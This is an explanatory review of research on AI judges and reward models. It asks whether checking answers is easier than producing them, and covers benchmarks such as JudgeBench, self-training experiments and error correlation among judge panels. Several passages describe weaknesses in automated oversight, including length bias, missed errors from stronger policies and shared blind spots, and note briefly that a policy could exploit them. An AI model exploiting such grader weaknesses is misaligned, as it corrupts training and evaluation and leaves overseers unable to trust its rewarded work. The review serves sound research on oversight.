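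Some models gain nothing from checking their own answers even in sudoku, which should be an ideal case for a judge. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small puzzles on a four-by-four grid, along with the rules for checking a solution. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Two of five models with at least 70 billion parameters also gained nothing.

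Yet most of the same models could improve their answers to school maths problems, which are less simple to check. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudoku. These models are now old, and current ones would find such small puzzles easy, but the result still shows that a judge can fail at a simple check.

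A test on newer models and much harder material is more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to olympiad problems, and mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps. Each model then marked its own steps. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they grade.

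This comparison is a weak test, though. A model that marked every step as right would score the share of steps that were right, and any model that rejects more wrong steps than right ones would beat that share. Claude Sonnet 4 beat it, but its scores across all three models' solutions imply that it rejected only about 44% of the wrong steps.

### When checking means solving again

The obvious way to check a long sum is to redo it and compare the answers. For a judge of equal ability, this is no easier than the policy's original task, but the judge can still produce a positive gap because a second attempt can reveal errors in the first.

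How much checking by repetition improves accuracy depends on whether the attempts go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gets a sum right 60% of the time, and a copy of it checks answers by repeating the sum. If the wrong answers are all different, none of them will match the copy's result, and every accepted answer will be right. If the wrong answers are all the same, the copy accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and accuracy after filtering is 69%. If the model gets a harder sum right only 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are again all the same, filtering reduces accuracy to 31%. Repeating the work favours the most common answer, whether or not it is right. The developer could get the same effect without a judge by sampling two answers and keeping those that agree.

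Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found evidence that a judge helps less when it shares the solver's errors. They had models from several families judge one another's answers to nine kinds of task, including logic puzzles, maths and factual questions. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in a different family. Models that were better at solving the tasks were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Judges helped less when their own answers were more similar to the solver's.

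### When the model either knows the fact or does not

Song and colleagues expected judging to add little on trivia questions because answering them requires no reasoning. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 72B was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than 0.3 percentage points. No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap between checking facts and producing them. To control how much a model had seen of each fact, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each, with no questions in the training data. During training, they asked each model to supply the answer, to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one. Models consistently learned to recognise the answer before they could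 produce it, and the gap usually closed with further training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed the same pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The gap between recognising and producing facts was largest for those with moderate coverage in public sources. Models could do neither for the most obscure facts and both for the best-known ones. More reasoning did not close the gap.

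One difference between the two studies is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues used the model's own errors, which are probably the ones it finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues found some evidence that plausible errors are harder to reject. When they asked which song held a certain place in the US charts, models were less likely to reject the song that held it a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten. A judge with the same knowledge as the policy will mostly see plausible errors, so Song and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to its performance. The averages in their study could also hide a gap for moderately well-known facts.

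When Davidson and colleagues changed the correct answer to a question about an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new answer and the old one. A judge that did this would reward a policy for outdated answers.

### Whether the gap lasts as models improve

*Mind the Gap* is usually cited for the claim that stronger models have a larger gap. Its results for the Qwen-2 models on school maths, with the judge reasoning before scoring, show why the choice of measure matters.

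| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The researchers averaged the relative gap across questions, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. The relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. The rise depended on how the researchers asked for a verdict, and it did not appear in the Qwen chat models they tested.

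Part of the rise could come from the formula. A judge that always accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a relative gap of 14% on a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, and 39% on one that it gets right 80% of the time, although the judge is no better. A larger relative gap is therefore weak evidence that judging has improved faster than answering. When Song and colleagues kept the judge the same and used a stronger model to write the answers, the gap shrank.

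The gain from self-checking had almost disappeared in the newer models that Lu and colleagues tested. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If they are right, the newer models can still check answers, but the model that writes an answer has already checked it before a judge of the same kind sees it.

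Training can also improve answers without improving judgement. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) proposed that generative models learn to produce good outputs more readily than to understand them, the reverse of what is usual in people. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested a similar idea by training some small Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems with known answers and others to judge solutions to such problems. The table shows how accurately both groups then judged another model's solutions.

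| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. The largest model's judgement did improve, so the two abilities are not completely separate. The models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. This suggests that developers can keep judgement from falling behind by training for it, though Chen and colleagues needed an answer key for that training.

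### How self-training uses up the gap

If a model improves by training on those of its own answers that it judged correct, its verdicts must contain useful information. Successful self-training is therefore evidence of a gap between the model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them, but the training also shrinks that gap. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own accepted answers to school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

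The answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was less likely to produce even one right answer in many attempts. Training had probably reinforced wrong answers that the judge accepted. This decline occurred when the researchers used the 72-billion-parameter model as judge, but not when they filtered with the true answers.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with two equations. They write U<sub>s</sub> for the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U<sub>v</sub> for its uncertainty about the answers it selects by judging. Lower values are better, and the gap is G = U<sub>s</sub> − U<sub>v</sub>. Both improve at a rate that depends on the gap:

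dU<sub>s</sub>/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU<sub>v</sub>/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here α and β set how fast solving and judging improve, k sets how strongly the gap drives improvement, and b/k is the gap at which progress stops. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). If solving improves faster than judging (α > β), the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k. The total improvement in ordinary answers is then:

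α / (α − β) × (initial gap − b/k)

For example, suppose the initial gap is 0.3 and b is zero. If judging does not improve, the model's ordinary answers improve by 0.3 and then stop. If judging improves half as fast as solving, the answers improve by 0.6, because judging keeps getting better while they catch up. In both cases the initial gap limits the total improvement.

The curves fit Sun and colleagues' experiments well, but they are based on the assumption that solving improves faster than checking. Another limitation is that the researchers' measure tracks a model's confidence, which can rise while the model settles on wrong answers. Even so, Song and colleagues' experiments and the equations both suggest that a judge with the same knowledge as the policy has only a temporary advantage. To keep teaching the policy, the judge needs information from another source, such as true answers,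 tools or a different model.

### Where a judge of equal ability has an advantage

The judge's advantage over the policy is most secure when it can reliably perform a short check, as with puzzles or proofs written in small steps. If it has to solve the problem again to check the answer, it helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the policy's, which favours a judge from another model family. On factual questions, its advantage is mainly on facts the policy recalls unreliably, and is smaller if the judge also rates the policy's errors as plausible. It may have no advantage on a long essay, where a one-sentence claim can take an hour to check. For writing and other work with no exact test, *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting outputs by a judge's approximate judgement can raise their expected quality but can't guarantee that any one of them is good.

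Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. But a judge that writes its own answer key loses the advantage of checking, because it has to produce answers again. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models were better at judging a given solution than at listing in advance everything that should count as acceptable, and that their lists excluded correct alternatives.

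A critic can also make checking easier by pointing to a specific error. Finding a security flaw in a large program may take a long search, but once a critic has identified the line and the input that triggers the flaw, a judge has only one claim to check.

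## Why judges scored near chance on hard items, and what later scores show

A direct way to test a judge is to show it one right response and one wrong one and ask which is better. By 2024 the best reward models chose correctly on up to 97% of the maths and code pairs in RewardBench, a popular benchmark. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used much harder pairs and reported that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, did little better than guessing. Newer models score far higher on the same pairs. Both JudgeBench results depend heavily on which questions the researchers kept and how they counted the verdicts.

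### How JudgeBench works

The researchers took hard questions from existing datasets whose answers a program can check. They then built each pair in four steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question several times.
2. A program checks each response. For most questions GPT-4o-mini checks it too, and the researchers discard any response on which the two disagree, since these are usually right answers in the wrong format.
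3. The researchers discard the question if all the responses are right or all are wrong.
4. They pair one right response with one wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so they share a style, and the right and wrong responses have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens). A judge therefore can't succeed by choosing the longer response or recognising which model wrote it.

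Each judge compares every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. A pair counts as correct if the judge picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Maths (56) | Code (42) | Overall |
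|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

GPT-4o's often-quoted score of 51% comes from a prompt that told the judge not to explain its choice. The score rose to 57% with the prompt used for the other rows, which had the judge write its own answer first and then compare the two responses with it.

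OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got the two highest scores. Switching o3-mini from low to high effort, which makes it work for longer, raised its score from 69% to 90% on reasoning but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge, where a judge that lacks a fact can't always work it out.

### What a guessing judge would score

Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score of random guessing, but a judge that guessed would score lower under their rule. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would have to be right twice to earn credit, so it would score ½ × ½ = 25%. If it could also declare a tie and chose among the three options at random, it would score 33%, because three of the nine possible combinations earn credit (right and right, right and tie, tie and right). GPT-4o scored 51% without a tie option, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

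However, 50% is the right baseline for another kind of ignorant judge. A judge that always prefers the response with the more confident opening would pick the same response in either order, and would score 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. To tell such a judge from one with some ability, we need to know how often a judge's choice changed with the order.

Tan and colleagues report this for several models trained specifically as judges. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53.4%, contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs, and was wrong both times on the other 27.7%. That makes 62.9% of its individual verdicts right. When its two verdicts agreed, they were right about twice as often as they were wrong, so the judge was weak but better than chance. JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1% and contradicted itself on 59.7% of pairs, which is close to what random guessing would produce. PandaLM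 scored only 13.1%, mainly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

The scoring rule also affects comparisons with reward models. A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the order doesn't change its scores, and guessing earns 50%. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that small specialised models can rival much stronger general ones. But only Sonnet could lose credit by contradicting itself when the order was swapped, so the tie probably understates its ability. On code, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

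### A consistent preference for longer answers

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-order test for responses that should draw only on a supplied text, such as summaries. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs. The paper correctly gives a random judge's score as 25%, and the best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

The benchmark sets an order of priorities. A judge should first check whether a response was right to answer or to refuse, then whether everything in it comes from the text, then whether it is complete, and finally whether it is concise. The results for o1 varied enormously between these criteria:

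| What separated the two responses | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongly refused to answer | 96.0% | – |
| One rightly refused to answer | 48.4% | – |
| Faithfulness to the text | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

On concise answers to questions, o1 scored below chance. It must often have chosen the same wrong response in both orders, and the wrong responses in these pairs were much longer (281 tokens on average, against 116). Without the two conciseness tests, o1 would have averaged 67%. Its actual average of 55% therefore reflects both some difficulty in finding errors and a separate bias toward longer answers. A policy could easily exploit such a consistent bias.

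Judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether six judges' explanations for their correct choices used the right criterion. When only the choices that passed this check were counted as correct, the judges' accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark.

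### How the choice of questions lowers the scores

JudgeBench contains only questions that the response-writing model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave five responses to each of 1,400 questions, and only 347 questions had both a right and a wrong response. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that the question survives this filter is:

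chance of keeping the question = 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

A question that GPT-4o gets right half the time has a 94% chance of staying in the set, compared with 5% for a question it gets right 99% of the time. So when GPT-4o is the judge, it mostly grades answers to questions it can't answer reliably itself, and writing its own answer first helps it little.

Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters by building 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Sonnet's score as judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Sonnet's pairs, slightly below the 56.6% it scored on its own, perhaps because a stronger model's errors are harder for any judge to spot. Sonnet's ability had not changed between the two tests, so a JudgeBench score depends partly on which model was uncertain about the benchmark's questions.

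This selection makes judges look worse than they would on a typical mix of questions, but it is reasonable for studying training. If the policy always gets a question right and the judge accepts every answer, the rewards are all the same and GRPO can't learn from them. The judge's verdicts therefore matter most on questions where the policy's results are mixed.

They also matter where every answer is wrong, as in the first section's example about substituting back. JudgeBench can't test this case because every pair contains a right response. A judge could score 100% by always picking the better response and still accept wrong answers when it had nothing better to compare them with.

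### Judges struggle with questions they cannot answer

Tan and colleagues also asked four models to answer the questions behind the pairs, to see whether judging is easier than solving. The table shows the percentage of questions they solved, followed by the percentage of pairs they judged correctly.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
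| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

The models' overall scores for judging and solving are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge a problem depends strongly on its ability to solve it. Judging was easier than solving for all four models in maths, but in code all four wrote a working program more often than they recognised one. The code result conflicts with the usual argument for AI judges, which is that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

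This match should be interpreted cautiously. The judging prompt told the models to solve each problem first, which encouraged them to judge by solving. The two percentages also have different baselines, since a guess can earn credit in judging but will almost never produce a working program. But a judge needed two consistent verdicts, while a solver needed only one good attempt, which may explain part of the judges' deficit in code.

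*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence because it compares judging and solving question by question. Three analysts each marked 1,200 responses from six models to questions on finance, maths and reasoning. Five of the models then judged responses one at a time, with no reference answer, a reference the judge had written itself, or one written by a person. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the analysts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

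| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a human reference, all three judges did much worse at grading questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human reference brought agreement on these questions to roughly the same level as on the others, so the judges mainly lacked the answer, rather than the questions being inherently harder to grade. A judge's own reference helped much less, as one would expect if it mostly repeated the judge's mistake.

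GPT-4o's overall agreement without a reference was 0.48, but most of the questions were ones it could answer. Its agreement was lower on those it couldn't, and that lower figure becomes the relevant one as policies move on to such questions. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weaker judge will give an increasingly poor signal as the policy pulls ahead of it.

### What a reference answer can and cannot do

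A good reference can matter more than a good judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed better with the analysts than GPT-4o did with references it had written itself. They also found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, were incorrect or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 wrongly placed a triangle's three corners on a line and gave its area as 0 instead of 3.

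Reference answers still help newer judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs and found a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match. For summaries, where many outputs are acceptable, the reference seemed to make the judge mark correct sentences as wrong, though the effect was small and depended on how the researchers counted errors.

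Deciding whether a report describes a known security flaw is much easier than finding flaws in code. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge with evidence about the real vulnerability agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. The researchers then checked every finding the judge had accepted in the study and found one mistake.

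A judge doesn't always follow its reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often graded answers by what they had learned instead. The replacements were artificial and sometimes implausible, but a judge whose training is out of date could override a correct reference in the same way.

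For a developer training a policy beyond what people can check, the larger problem is getting reference answers at all. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, an expert took about an hour to create each new finance question.

### Scores on the same benchmarks since 2024

Judges improved quickly on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, already scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o under the same prompt and scoring rule.

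Scores from later papers are not all comparable with the original ones, because some papers use a different rule. *RTLC* (2026), for instance, counts the share of single verdicts that are right, so guessing scores 50%. The difference matters less for very good judges. If 90% of a judge's verdicts are right across both orders, it is right both times on at least 80% of pairs, since the wrong verdicts can affect at most 20% of pairs. A judge with 70% of its verdicts right might be right both times on only 40%.

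Reward models are easier to compare over time because the order of the responses doesn't affect them. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.3% in Tan and colleagues' tests. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), its successor of the same size scored 76.4%, while Qwen3-32B, a much larger general model used as a judge, scored 61.5%.

Better procedures have also helped, without further training. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, reported state-of-the-art results on JudgeBench with an unmodified judge. Their system lists the differences between two responses, then writes criteria that address them. The judge scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program outside the model takes a weighted average of the scores.

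Some of the progress on old benchmarks may come from models having seen the data. Tan and colleagues suspected this of RewardBench, and JudgeBench has now been public for two years. *RewardBench 2* used new and harder material, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Much of that drop may come from a change in format rather than from inflated scores, since random guessing scores 50% on the original and 25% on the new version. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Qwen3-32B fell from 86.8% on RewardBench to 73.2% on RewardBench 2, but scored 82.7% when the new items were presented as pairs.

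### Why better scores do not show that judges kept pace

The responses in JudgeBench date from 2024. A 2026 judge that does well on them has shown that it can grade GPT-4o, a model that no longer needs grading. The newer judge may also be no better than older ones at checking responses. If it can now answer almost all the questions itself, it can solve each problem and pick the response that matches its own answer.

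This method would fail again on new pairs built the same way. The researchers would keep the questions that the 2026 policy gets right only sometimes, and a judge of similar ability would be as unsure of its own answers as GPT-4o was in 2024.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment with Sonnet, GPT-4o and Sonnet each judged pairs built from their own responses. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs. Sonnet scored 44.8% on its own, even though it was the better judge on GPT-4o's pairs. If anything, this suggests that judges were falling behind the models they grade, but the comparison covers only two models from the same year, and the two sets of pairs have different proportions of each subject.

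### What current judges miss in proofs

Several 2026 studies tested judges on harder, more recent material. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) paired correct proofs with flawed ones, all written in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof in 46% to 72% of pairs, depending on the type of flaw, and GPT-5.2 in 26% to 46%. Claude did worst when the flawed proof differed only slightly from the correct one.

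These scores are low, but they can't be compared directly with 50%. Some small models scored zero on almost every type of flaw, which can't happen by guessing, so the scoring evidently penalises judges for something other than picking the wrong proof, such as giving no clear verdict. The flaws were also deliberate.

CompassJudger-14B, a model trained specifically for grading, was right on 100% of pairs in which the bad proof contained Python code, which doesn't belong in a formal proof, but on only 2% of pairs in which the bad proof was wrong and long-winded. It could recognise something out of place but apparently favoured length, much as o1 did on ContextualJudgeBench. This does little harm for formal proofs, because a proof checker can replace the judge, but there is often no such substitute for proofs in ordinary language.

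*GTBench* (2026) examined proofs of that kind in graduate-level graph theory. Human experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs and an AI judge accepted 82%. These similar totals don't show that the judge and the experts accepted the same proofs, and across all the models tested, the judge's agreement with one expert was only moderate. On one topic, experts found that four models had invented or misstated a theorem that their proofs depended on. The judge also marked these proofs down, but for using the wrong method, so a policy that received this feedback would learn little about the real mistake.

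The olympiad proofs from the previous section support the same conclusion, since Claude Sonnet 4 rejected fewer than half of the wrong steps in them. In all these cases the judge had to find a small error in a long, otherwise sound argument.

### What current judges miss in agents' work

Judges did better at grading legal research by AI agents, where they had a list of specific requirements to check. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared their verdicts with experts' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.726 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.715. GPT-5.4's score fell only to 0.705 when the researchers left out four questions on which almost all the labels were the same, so its agreement did not depend on those easy questions.

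Even so, these judges made many mistakes. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the requirements, and the experts passed 67.7%. These rates, its kappa, and its ratio of false acceptances to false rejections (about 1 to 1.3) imply that it agreed with the experts on roughly 87% of requirements and passed about one in six of those the experts failed. Claude and Gemini were stricter, with more than three false rejections for each false acceptance. A developer might prefer false rejections in training, since a false acceptance rewards a policy for bad work.

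When standards are less specific, judges disagree about how good the work is. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges graded AI agents on real requests from scientists. The strictest judge put 61.1% of its scores below the acceptable line and the most lenient put 38.8% there, so at least one was far off. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and a judge, and it scored its closest rival, Claude Opus 5, 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. *Legal Research Bench* found no such favouritism, perhaps because its detailed requirements left less room for it.

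AI judges also often disagree with people on professional tasks. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts agreed with a small Gemini judge on 23 of 32 comparisons of an AI model's work (72%), though with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be 55% or 85%. Human experts may not agree with each other much more often, so part of the disagreement could be a matter of taste.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges comparing responses on five separate criteria. Both did poorly, but better than a baseline that always gives the most common verdict for each criterion. On a measure that gives equal weight to rare and common verdicts, GPT-5 scored 39.9 and Gemini 42.5, against 25.7 for the baseline. Their plain accuracy was lower than the baseline's (58.9% and 59.3%, against 65.4%), but plain accuracy is misleading here for the reason given in the first section.

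Some of the disagreement between judges is about facts rather than taste. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare responses on 87 qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. When two judges pick different responses on a question of fact, one of them is usually wrong.

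### Why a panel of strong judges adds little

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that taking a vote among several judges is less effective at fixing these errors when the judges are among the strongest models. Six frontier judges were right 89% of the time on RewardBench, but they tended to be wrong on the same items. The previous section gave some evidence that a judge from another model family helps, but the errors of two frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of two Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

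If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, one can estimate how many independent judges they are worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For six judges with an average correlation of 0.44, this gives the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges, whose errors were different, doubled that to 3.8. On a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier judges' accuracy was only 68%, and their errors were about as strongly correlated. So when strong judges all accept an answer, a developer learns little more than from asking two of them, and if a policy finds an error that one judge misses, the others will often miss it too.

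## How a stronger policy changes the errors a judge must find

A judge's score depends on how hard the questions are, how capable the judge is, and which model wrote the answers. JudgeBench could not separate these influences because changing the model that wrote the answers also changed the questions. Zhou and colleagues studied each influence separately and found that judges still accept a stronger policy's right answers but reject far fewer of its wrong ones.

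### Fifteen models grading one another

The experiment used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both policy and judge. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and had known answers. There were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that required reasoning about a short text or a scientific problem.

1. Each model answered each question 64 times.
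2. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average share of right answers across all 15 models.
3. They picked eight of each model's answers to each question, four right and four wrong where possible.
4. Every judge read these answers without a reference, wrote out its reasoning, and accepted or rejected each one.

Strong and weak policies fail on different questions, which could make a comparison between them unfair. For these comparisons, the researchers therefore measured the true negative rate only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once, and the true positive rate only on questions that every model had got right at least once.

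### Why judges reject right answers to hard problems

Judges accepted fewer right answers as problems became harder. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected.

The main reason seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the model's. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the right colour. A small Qwen model gave this answer, but GPT-4o, as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected it.

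Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for mistakes in the solutions GPT-4o wrote as part of its verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. The policy's wrong answers match the judge's choice half the time, so the judge rejects only half of them. Its balanced accuracy is 25%. Judges did score below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

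### Why stronger policies' errors are harder to detect

Judges accepted most right answers from every policy, and nearly all of those from the strongest. They rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the policy was stronger. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in all three subjects.

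Weaker models make more errors that a judge can spot without solving the problem. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the chance that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted this case among the even sums and gave a probability of 100%. The judge rejected the answer. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong.

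To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing conclusions. These flaws became less common as policies grew stronger.

The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect. The judge and the stronger policy are both Qwen models and may share mistakes. Some answer keys may also be wrong. Every model will seem to fail a question with a wrong key, so the question stays in the comparison. A judge that accepts a strong policy's right answer to it then appears to have missed an error. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because about four in five of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors would have to be right answers.

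### How much a better judge helps

On average across all questions, models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. The correlation was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it was above 0.9.

On hard problems, a stronger judge helped little. In maths, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and in the other subjects it barely rose. On one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but as judges both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even their best judges could not solve these problems reliably enough to check them. If so, a newer judge that could solve them should do better, although a newer policy would also make its mistakes on harder problems.

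Being able to solve a problem was not always enough to judge answers to it well. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both answered almost everything correctly, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points. A model that can solve a problem can still mark a wrong answer as correct when the argument for it is plausible.

### The effect on accepted answers

The table applies Qwen2.5-72B's two true negative rates to 1,000 answers from each of two policies. The policies' accuracies and the judge's true positive rate of 95% are invented.

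| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 200 |
| True negative rate | 68% | 17% |
| Right answers accepted | 475 | 760 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 166 |
| Errors among all answers | 50% | 20% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 25% | 18% |

Keeping only the answers the judge accepts halves the error rate for the weaker policy but barely changes it for the stronger one. The judge accepts about the same number of wrong answers from both, although the stronger policy makes fewer than half as many errors. If the judge had rejected 68% of the stronger policy's errors, as it did for the weaker policy, only 8% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

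The same change would slow training. Youden's J falls from 0.63 to 0.12, and the difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers falls from about 1.3 to 0.5, by the formula of Rad and colleagues in the first section. The policy would still learn in the right direction if the judge's errors were random, but it would receive full reward for 83% of its wrong answers.

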